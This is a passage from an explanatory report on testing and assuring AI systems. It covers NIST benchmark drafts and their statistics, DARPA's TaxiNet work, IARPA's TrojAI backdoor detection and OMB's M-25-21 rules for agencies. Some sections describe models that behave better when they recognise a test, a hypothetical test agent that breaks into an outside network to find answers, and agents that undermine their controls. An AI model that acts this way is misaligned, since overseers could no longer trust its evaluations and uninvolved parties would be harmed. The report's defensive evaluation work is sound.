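| Define and construct | Choose measures of speed and accuracy, and design a test on past questions, a red-team exercise and a trial with claimants |
| Apply and measure | Run all three and record the results, including cases where testers disagreed about the right answer |
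| Synthesise and interrogate | Compare the results, list what nobody tested, and decide whether the evidence supports a launch |

Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests, because organisations can become good at completing an assessment without assessing the right risk. This concern is fair, but the lack of a standard list also lets a supplier choose tests that its product will pass. A buyer can learn little from a supplier's claim to have completed a TEVV-Athlon without seeing what the supplier measured and what it left out.

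NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a narrower draft, AI 800-2. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and an automated benchmark is scored without a person marking each answer. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but says they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

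Small choices in running a benchmark can change the result a lot. According to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, the draft calls for evaluators to record settings such as how much reasoning the model does before answering. It also gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If an agent solves a task on 40% of attempts and can recognise a correct solution, five independent attempts give it a 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, chance of success, but an agency that can run it only once per claim should expect 40%.

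Automated marking needs its own validation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) notes that the marker is often another language model. Suppose such a marker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time would score 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, so the marker would seem accurate. But a model that is right 50% of the time would score 55%, so a real gap of 20 points would appear as 14. The agency can detect these marking errors by having caseworkers mark a sample of the same answers.

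NIST has also published AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmarks, and is now moving beyond automated tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it seeks comments on a draft about uplift, the difference an AI system makes to what people can do.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TEVV standard | A general framework of concepts and processes | Outline only, on NIST's project page as updated on 30 July 2026 |
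| AI 200-2 | The TEVV-Athlon framework | First public draft, 7 August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks for language models | First public draft, 30 January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for benchmark results | Published; announced on 19 February 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Evaluating uplift | First public draft, 24 November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

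The TEVV standard is the furthest from being finished. NIST plans to submit a full draft to the committee that represents the US in international work on AI standards. If the international body takes it up, NIST will have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. The standard would be voluntary and would not prescribe particular methods, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast. NIST is further along with a companion draft on documenting models and datasets for the public, which it released in July 2026. That draft could help buyers who have no access to the training data.

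### How uncertain is a benchmark score?

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 80%. If the questions are a random sample of the kind the agency cares about, the standard error of the score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028.

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side, from 74.5% to 85.5%, so a rival model that scores 84% may be no better. Because both models answered the same questions, the fairest comparison is question by question. If the rival was right on 20 questions that the first model got wrong, and wrong on 12 that the first got right, the gap is 8 ÷ 200, or 4 points, with an interval of about 5.5 points either way. The agency would need a longer test to tell which model is better.

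Asking a model ten different questions once each provides much more information than asking it one question ten times. Language models can give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks each piece of text partly at random. But repeating a question doesn't show whether the model can answer other kinds of questions.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. With n questions and k runs of each, the variance (the squared standard error) of the score as an estimate of generalised accuracy is

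B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k),

where B measures how much the model's success rate varies between questions, and W how much its results vary between runs of the same question. For benchmark accuracy, the first term disappears because the questions are fixed.

A hypothetical model always answers 60% of questions correctly and answers the other 40% correctly half the time. Its average score is 80%, B is 0.06 and W is 0.10. The 95% intervals are as follows.

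| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | ±6.2 points | ±7.8 points |
| 100 questions, 10 times each | ±2.0 points | ±5.2 points |
| 1,000 questions, once each | ±2.0 points | ±2.5 points |

The second and third tests both produce 1,000 answers. An evaluator who treated the answers in the second test as independent would report an interval of ±2.5 points for generalised accuracy, less than half the correct width. Even unlimited runs would only narrow the correct interval to ±4.8 points, because the 100 questions might be easier or harder than usual. A benefits agency will face new questions every day, so it needs to know generalised accuracy.

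Repeated runs also show whether a model handles the same question consistently. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%: solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. If the assistant's errors followed that pattern, the agency might be able to identify the difficult questions and send them to staff. Two claimants with the same question could more easily get conflicting advice if the errors instead resembled those on the logic task.

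AI 800-3 also recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. It often gives narrower intervals than simpler methods, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can check some of those assumptions, and NIST wants them to disclose the ones they make.

### When the benchmark measures the wrong thing

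The interval around a benchmark score accounts for chance but not for flaws in the test. One common flaw is contamination, where the model's training data included the test questions or their answers. If a model would get 70% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. A longer benchmark with the same share of memorised questions would give a narrower interval, but still around 76% rather than 70%.

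According to DCOD, the AI 800-2 draft recommends adding a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, to test data. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on a file containing it. Failure to reproduce it is weaker evidence that the model hasn't trained on the test questions, since somebody may have copied them without the string or reworded them.

A better defence is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that NIST started a programme called AITE in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't access. Researchers and other experts can contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them. An agency can also write questions from its own recent cases, but testing through an API sends those questions to the provider, so the contract should forbid the provider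 from keeping them or training on them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

Mistakes in the answer key matter most when scores are high. If 10 of the 200 answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A model that scores 98% must have matched at least six of the wrong answers, which suggests contamination of its training data more than ability.

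NIST's work for AI 800-3 shows how evaluators can audit a benchmark. NIST used the results of 22 leading models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels, which range from hard undergraduate level to expert, were only weakly related to the difficulty for models. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

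If the first explanation is right, a buyer can't assume that a model which handles expert questions will also handle easy ones. The difficulty estimates can also help find faulty questions. For example, if the strongest models consistently miss a question that weaker ones get right, somebody should check the answer key. But the audit can't show whether the benchmark resembles any particular agency's work.

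Even a clean benchmark can fail to predict results in the field. Suppose the assistant gives correct advice on 90% of well-written test questions, but 40% of actual claimants leave out an important fact, and it advises only 60% of those claimants correctly. Its accuracy in use would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 78%. More well-written questions wouldn't reveal this drop, but a trial with claimants probably would. NIST's pilot included field tests for this reason, and GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes an official saying that human testers can help reveal effects nobody knew about in advance.

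The problem gets worse once a score becomes a target. According to Marks, the TEVV-Athlon draft cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure when people aim for it. If the agency pays its supplier according to the share of questions the assistant resolves without a caseworker, the supplier could raise that share by making caseworkers harder to reach. The draft recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including real-world tests. This makes it harder to improve the scores without improving the service, although a supplier could still tune the assistant to each test it knows about.

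### Models that recognise a test

Dalrymple and colleagues worried that a system might behave well only when it detects a test. Researchers have since found that some language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, and that some break rules less often when their written reasoning mentions being tested. This evidence is incomplete, partly because a model's written reasoning doesn't include everything that affects its answer. A model may also behave differently in tests without any intention to deceive, because it has learned different responses to the artificial wording of a test and the untidy wording of a real request.

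This undermines calculations based on failure-free tests, which assume that a system fails as often in testing as in use. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut on 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 3,000 test tasks, it would take the shortcut about three times instead of 30, so testers would estimate a rate of 0.1%. If it recognised every test, no number of such tests would reveal the problem.

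Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by using real past cases, with personal details replaced, instead of neat invented ones. They can also run the agent alongside staff on live cases without letting its output take effect, then compare its behaviour with the earlier test results. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the tests, whatever caused it. The developer can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, but a buyer with only API access can't.

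### Agents that reach real systems

An agent can do damage during a test. For example, an agent in a cybersecurity test might have to find hidden answers on a practice network. If it can reach the internet, it might break into an outside company's computers to look for the answers. This would be an extreme form of Goodhart's law, because the agent would harm an uninvolved company in pursuit of a score.

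In 2026, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers of the most advanced models. The practices cover incidents in training and evaluation where agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them. ExecutiveGov reports that the recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, notifying the government and confirming containment before the agents resume work.

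A test of an agent therefore needs its own hazard analysis. The benefits agency could build a copy of its payment system with invented claimants, give the agent passwords that work nowhere else and block its access to the internet. Controls outside the agent should enforce these limits, because the model may not follow an instruction to stay within the test. The agent should also have no access to the program that scores the test. Before the test starts, staff should try to get out of the test system themselves, because internet access may still be open even if they believe a setting blocks it.

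But isolation makes a test less realistic, so the agent may be more likely to recognise that it is being tested, and the results may be a poorer guide to how it behaves in use. The agency can reduce this problem by giving the agent access in stages. After the isolated test, the agent could read real records without being able to change them, then propose changes for caseworkers to approve. If caseworkers check 300 independent proposals and find no serious errors, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of proposals contain serious errors, provided that the caseworkers would have noticed them.

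At that stage the agency might let the agent make small changes alone. An error rate just under 1% would still allow nearly 100 serious errors in every 10,000 changes, so the payment system should cap how many changes the agent can make before somebody reviews a sample. If the cap were 200, a fault that appeared after an update could affect at most 200 claims before the next review.

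## What have government research programmes on AI assurance delivered?

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) helped put verification and validity on the AI research agenda. It first appeared in 2015 and was the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. It divides work on robust AI into verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security and human control. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can therefore still behave badly if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

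Governments have funded several research programmes on AI assurance. A programme can produce published methods, tools that outsiders can use, or a fielded or certified system that relies on its work. Many programmes publish a lot of research that is never used in a working system, so each kind of output should be judged separately.

### Assured Autonomy

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, began its Assured Autonomy programme in about 2018. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the goal as "continual assurance" for vehicles and other physical systems with learned components. Engineers provisionally assure the system at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its surroundings change. Existing approaches, by contrast, assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. In the earlier braking example, a monitor would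 withdraw the assurance when the road froze.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes an 18-month first phase that ended with demonstrations on three kinds of vehicle.

| Vehicle | Teams | Tools | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Boeing with UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT | VerifAI, which searches simulations for failures, and a safety monitor | Follow a centreline on the ground and avoid obstacles |
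| Polaris MRZR, a military land vehicle | US Army with HRL Laboratories | Computer-checked proofs, and a monitor that measures departures from the mathematical model | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman with Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania | ALC, a set of tools for designing, training and checking learned components | Inspect a structure on the seabed without a map |

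DARPA's public descriptions of the programme don't give its total cost. SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* puts the research institute's share at $2.02 million.

### TaxiNet, a network that steers an aircraft on the ground

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A camera on the right wing sends pictures to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle. The controller has no other source of information, so if the network's position estimate is always wrong by 3 metres, the aircraft will settle about 3 metres from the line.

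*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes flight-simulator tests of Boeing's main requirement, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the runway centreline. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it had trained on, so they didn't know in advance where the gaps in its training might be. They used VerifAI to vary the starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the line, they allowed it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres, and it then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

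TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55% of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9% the aircraft left the runway. Those figures aren't estimates of its failure rate at a real airport, because the researchers gave every daylight hour equal weight and started some runs with the aircraft pointing 30 degrees away from the line. When the team replayed failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft always met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network rather than the controller.

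The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. Its performance was also erratic on clear, bright afternoons, which was harder to explain. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared.

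They then retrained the network on the same number of new images, chosen in three different ways.

| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New images from random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day. But the last version, which improved at the crossing, did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the team trained the 82% version on more images of the crossing, and its success rate fell to 73%. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but that TaxiNet was a simple prototype which nobody intended to deploy.

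The programme also tested its safety methods on a real aircraft. According to DARPA, the methods detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it, and they stopped the aircraft when the camera's view was noisy or blocked. DARPA doesn't report the number of runs or how often the monitor raised a false alarm, so the test shows that the methods can work on a real aircraft, but not how reliably.

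Researchers at Stanford University, with funding from NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), later produced a formal guarantee for the same taxiing task. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used the approach described earlier, in which a second network generates the camera images. They trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Then they divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated every steering angle the steering network could output in each.

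The group proved that an aircraft starting on the runway and pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead would reach a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The group left other weather and times of day, the conditions that had caused trouble for Boeing's network, to future work. The network in the proof read images of only 8 by 16 pixels and was much simpler than the 24-layer version of TaxiNet described in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023).

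*SAVER* (2024) shows how much the set of images matters. With random noise added to each pixel, an aircraft that started 5 metres off the line and taxied for 100 metres was less than 90% likely to get within 1 metre of it. This doesn't contradict the proof, which did not cover noisy images.

### What became of Assured Autonomy's results

Assured Autonomy did well at producing methods. Researchers still use TaxiNet as a test problem, including in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024). *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* also lists a neural network verification competition, presumably VNN-COMP, among the programme's achievements.

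The programme also produced usable tools. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal is intended to provide publicly available software for commercial and military developers, and Fremont and colleagues released their extensions to VerifAI. Specialists can download such software, but a vehicle manufacturer may not be able to fit it into its design process.

There is little sign that the programme's tools are used in service. The briefing charts describe release through the Pentagon's AI centre only as "planned". DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a web page from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists the programme, which shows interest but not adoption. None of these documents names a fielded or certified system that uses the tools.

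*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a set of slides by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, describes a demonstration of collision avoidance on Boeing test aircraft. A neural network planned the avoidance manoeuvres, and a monitor could switch to a backup planner. The team also tried a deliberately defective network. The slides don't say who funded the demonstration, but Cofer had worked on Assured Autonomy, as had Collins, Boeing and the Kestrel Institute.

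Formal verification showed that the collision-avoidance network failed to turn the aircraft away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, although it always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. Collins also worked with EASA, the European aviation regulator, on a 2023 report about using formal methods to check learned components. Such work can influence certification even if none of the programme's software is used on an aircraft.

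Cofer thought that simple networks with a few numerical inputs could eventually meet even the strictest requirements, but that complex networks could not yet do so. He named vision as the hardest case, so TaxiNet's vision task is likely to be among the last that engineers can certify.

### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, tried to find trojans in finished AI models. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and can set off with a trigger. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a trojan because the model works normally until the trigger appears. The programme focused on finished models because buyers usually can't inspect the training data of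 a model somebody else built.

Work began in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added methods for removing trojans. The teams submitted detection programs, which the testers ran on clean and trojaned models that the teams had not seen. Results appeared on a public leaderboard. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe two main ways of detecting a trojan:

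- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works less well as models grow.
- Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct an input that would set off the trojan. It takes far more computation and was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models.

Detectors often failed when applied to a different type of AI, such as text instead of images, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Many were also sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. Removing a trojan with certainty, without damaging the model's normal performance, remains unsolved.

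Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, yet in one round the best detectors from four teams separated clean from trojaned language models perfectly. This is partly because the official test only used triggers that worked more than 95% of the time, which made it easier. When the testers later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing.

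Twelve models is a small sample, and in a round on question-answering models, unreliable triggers made little difference. But an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a trigger that works 95% of the time. TrojAI also largely didn't examine reasoning models, agents, or models with more than about seven billion parameters.

False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that detectors flag as trojans. If one in 1,000 downloaded models contained a trojan, and a detector caught every trojan but also flagged 2% of clean models, about 20 of every 21 alarms would be false. Shortcuts are still worth finding, because an attacker could exploit them and they may cause errors even without an attacker. Reese and colleagues report that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix such flaws.

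TrojAI produced many methods, as well as public datasets that other researchers can use to test their detectors. IARPA had also wanted software that engineers could easily integrate and run before deployment. Reese and colleagues describe the programme's impact on business and government but name no organisation that uses the detectors.

### Later US programmes

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (**GARD**) programme began at about the same time as TrojAI and studied attacks on a model's inputs, such as stickers on stop signs. Its researchers released Armory, an open-source test bed for comparing defences, and contributed to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Developers can use both to measure how well a defence holds up against known attacks, but neither can guarantee protection against new ones.

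**Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.** NSF launched this $20 million grant programme in 2023 with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It supports university research on how to demonstrate, with evidence, that learned systems are safe, including in situations their designers did not foresee. The first round of grants totalled about $11 million. Grants of this kind can realistically be expected to produce published methods rather than certified products.

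DARPA's *AIQ* (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) describes a programme to find mathematical guarantees of what a generative model can do, and when and why it will do it. DARPA argues that tests resembling school quizzes give no reason to expect the same answers when someone rewords the questions.

Some teams in DARPA's AIQ programme develop theories that predict a model's results, and another team tests the predictions. A theory might predict that a model will answer between 80% and 85% of a new set of questions correctly. Kitware, a software company, has a $3.7 million contract to build the testing toolkit, MAGNET, and run the evaluations, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). That account describes the toolkit's design and a workshop paper but does not report a test of any theory. DARPA's hypothesis is that a model's performance can be guaranteed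 in this way, and nobody has yet published evidence from the programme that this is true for a full-scale model.

Another DARPA programme, **CLARA**, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that each project can receive up to $2 million over 15 months, with an optional nine more. It is too early to expect results, because proposals were due on 17 April 2026 and a full-length project will run until at least April 2028.

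CLARA's planned outputs include open-source software and a library for connecting different teams' systems. But a reasoning program can only work with the facts it receives. If a learned component wrongly reports that a patient has no allergy, the program can recommend a dangerous drug even if its reasoning is flawless.

**AI Forge.** DARPA runs this programme with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. University teams are to work on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, with access to the computing power and models of leading AI companies. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for those teams, draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight such companies. Four of its research challenges bear directly on reliability:

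- Predictive evaluation aims for test results that predict how an agent will perform in use. Testers would disturb the agent's surroundings instead of only watching it, and would estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures.
- Verifiable steerability aims for models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high.
- Provenance means a verifiable record of where each part of a system came from, including parts written by other AI systems. It also includes comparing the behaviour of successive versions, which would help a buyer whose supplier keeps replacing the model.
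- Credible benchmarking aims for measures of resistance to attack that are good enough to support certification decisions.

The guide, which DARPA plans to update every six months, contains no budget or results. For now, it is useful mainly for showing what remains unsolved. DARPA says today's static benchmarks for agents don't credibly predict real-world performance. An agency that buys an agent based on these benchmarks is therefore relying on evidence that DARPA considers inadequate.

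### Programmes in the UK and France

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme began at the University of York in 2018 with £12 million from the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, so it is not strictly a government programme. Its best-known result is AMLAS, the method for building safety cases described earlier, and it also published guidance for complete autonomous systems. The university has continued the work through its Centre for Assuring Autonomy. A written method is easier to adopt than research software because a company can follow it without changing its product. Adoption is hard to count, though, because companies often keep their safety cases confidential.

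The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, to build the combination of world model, specification and verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, AI systems that would use those tools to produce proofs, and trials in areas such as energy and transport. ARIA intended to put £18 million into a single new organisation for the AI part. It later dropped that plan and concentrated on the mathematical tools.

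The change makes the programme less dependent on a new organisation building advanced AI, but also moves it further from its most ambitious goal. Better tools for writing specifications and checking proofs would be useful on their own, though they would not show that anyone can model a power grid or a hospital accurately enough for proofs about the model to be of much use in practice.

France's Confiance.ai ran from 2021 to 2024 with a budget of about €45 million. It brought research institutes together with companies including Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales, and produced a method covering the whole development process and a catalogue of software tools. The partners tried these on their own industrial problems. Involving future users probably makes the tools more practical than those from a purely academic project, but getting from a trial on a company's data to a certified product still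 takes further work.

### Is adoption a fair test?

There is a good argument against judging basic research by early adoption. In 2017, Reluplex was so slow that it could have been dismissed as impractical, but by 2026 other tools could check the same small collision-avoidance networks in minutes. A funder that required a product in service within two or three years might have ended this work before it became useful.

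Researchers also don't control when a regulator will accept a new kind of evidence. The aviation industry was still writing its process for machine learning when Cofer gave his talk in 2023, so even an excellent tool could not have had an established place in certification. Early adoption can also be a bad sign, as it was with Epic's sepsis model.

This defence works better for NSF's grants than for programmes that promised usable products. IARPA wanted detectors that engineers could easily integrate, and DARPA wanted tools that companies and the armed forces would use. It is fair to ask whether they achieved this, although it is too early to answer for a programme like AIQ.

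TrojAI tested its detectors on systems that the detectors' developers had never seen, and published the failures. Testing on unseen systems is reasonable for a tool that isn't yet in service. The results are more useful to a potential buyer than a report of a successful demonstration that omits the number of runs.

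## What must civilian agencies check before they use AI?

US civilian agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The count includes planned uses, pilots, and the roughly 9% of uses that agencies had already retired. It excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which follow other rules.

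The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies operate, set the main rule on checking these systems in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. It requires testing before deployment only for high-impact AI, a label agencies gave to 12% of the uses they reported.

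### Which uses count as high-impact

The first section's definition of high-impact AI comes from M-25-21. The AI's output must be "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That effect can be on rights, safety, critical infrastructure, sensitive government assets, or access to things like housing, credit or government services.

OMB lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, controlling the movements of robots that could seriously injure people, identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreign nationals who want to enter the US, and screening applicants for federal jobs. The list also includes detecting fraud against government services, so it would cover the fraud detector in the first section.

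An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision. The agency also has to publish a summary. A system is exempt if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision it informs, but OMB doesn't explain how much influence makes a basis "principal". Having a person make the final decision doesn't automatically exempt a system.

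Much of this comes from M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the Biden administration issued and M-25-21 replaced. All seven practices that M-25-21 requires have a counterpart in M-24-10. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* points out that both administrations also used the phrase "a principal basis".

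The 2025 version, M-25-21, merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI categories into one. It dropped a duty to notify people when the use of AI led to a decision against them. It also narrowed the presumption that a listed use is covered. M-24-10 applied that presumption if the AI would control or significantly influence the outcome, whereas M-25-21 applies it only if the AI is a principal basis for the outcome.

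### The seven practices

| Practice | What the agency must do for high-impact AI |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, expected benefit, data, possible harms and costs, get an internal review, and have the official who accepts the risk sign it |
| Monitoring | Keep testing and reviewing, so as to notice changes in the AI, its data or its setting |
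| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take account of what they say |

The required checks are mostly validation. Tests must reflect the setting where the AI will be used, and the impact assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process, a comparison that was missing when hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model.

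OMB requires agencies to test an AI system even when they can't see its source code, model or data, and gives two examples of how to do it. The agency can send queries and observe the outputs, or it can give the vendor evaluation data and get the results back. The second method is weaker because the vendor runs the test and sees the questions. OMB separately encourages agencies to make sure that vendors don't train on test data. An agency that has to use the second method could send new cases each time, withhold the answers and score the outputs itself.

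M-25-21 sets no performance threshold. The fraud detector whose flags were wrong 84% of the time could complete all seven practices and enter service if an official accepted the risk in writing. A single threshold for every agency would make little sense, since the rule covers uses as different as reading medical scans and translating interviews. But OMB could have told each agency to write down its own threshold before testing, which would make it harder to rationalise a poor result afterwards.

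M-25-21 also does not specify a test standard, so an agency can decide how many cases to test and how to choose them. If it tests 50 independent cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%.

Finally, the independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have helped develop the AI. The reviewer's job is to review the impact assessment, not to repeat the tests or examine the system. The agency must record the reviewer's comments and show them to the official who accepts the risk, but that official can sign despite any objections.

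### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Pilot programs are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where feasible. OMB does not set a maximum number of people or months for a pilot.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that the practice would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

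Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. But the agency itself decides whether a use is high-impact and whether it complies, which weakens an otherwise strong penalty. OMB states that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who suspects that an agency skipped its tests can't rely on the memorandum alone in court.

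### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results of an inquiry to 28 agencies.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
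| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
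| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not respond |

Veterans Affairs did the most visible work, and its 90 uses include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. But a completed field shows only that the agency reported doing something, not how many patients were in the test or how often the tool was wrong.

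Some of the reclassifications may be right. A general office assistant like Copilot, for example, is probably not a principal basis for many decisions about people. The Energy Department's waiver of independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory is odder, because the department had classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant it didn't need a waiver.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its update in late July, almost four months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes that made the record less informative:

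- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason, and erased the safeguards it had previously listed.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025.
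- ICE listed a translation tool as deployed since June 2025, although the January inventory had described it as pre-deployment.

DHS also made some changes in the other direction. It reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, and ICE retired "Hurricane Score", which had rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. The licence plate reader is the most worrying case because DHS moved it into a category that doesn't require the seven practices. The inventory doesn't show whether ICE also reduced the scale of the reader's use, as the pilot exemption requires.

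### The argument over "principal basis"

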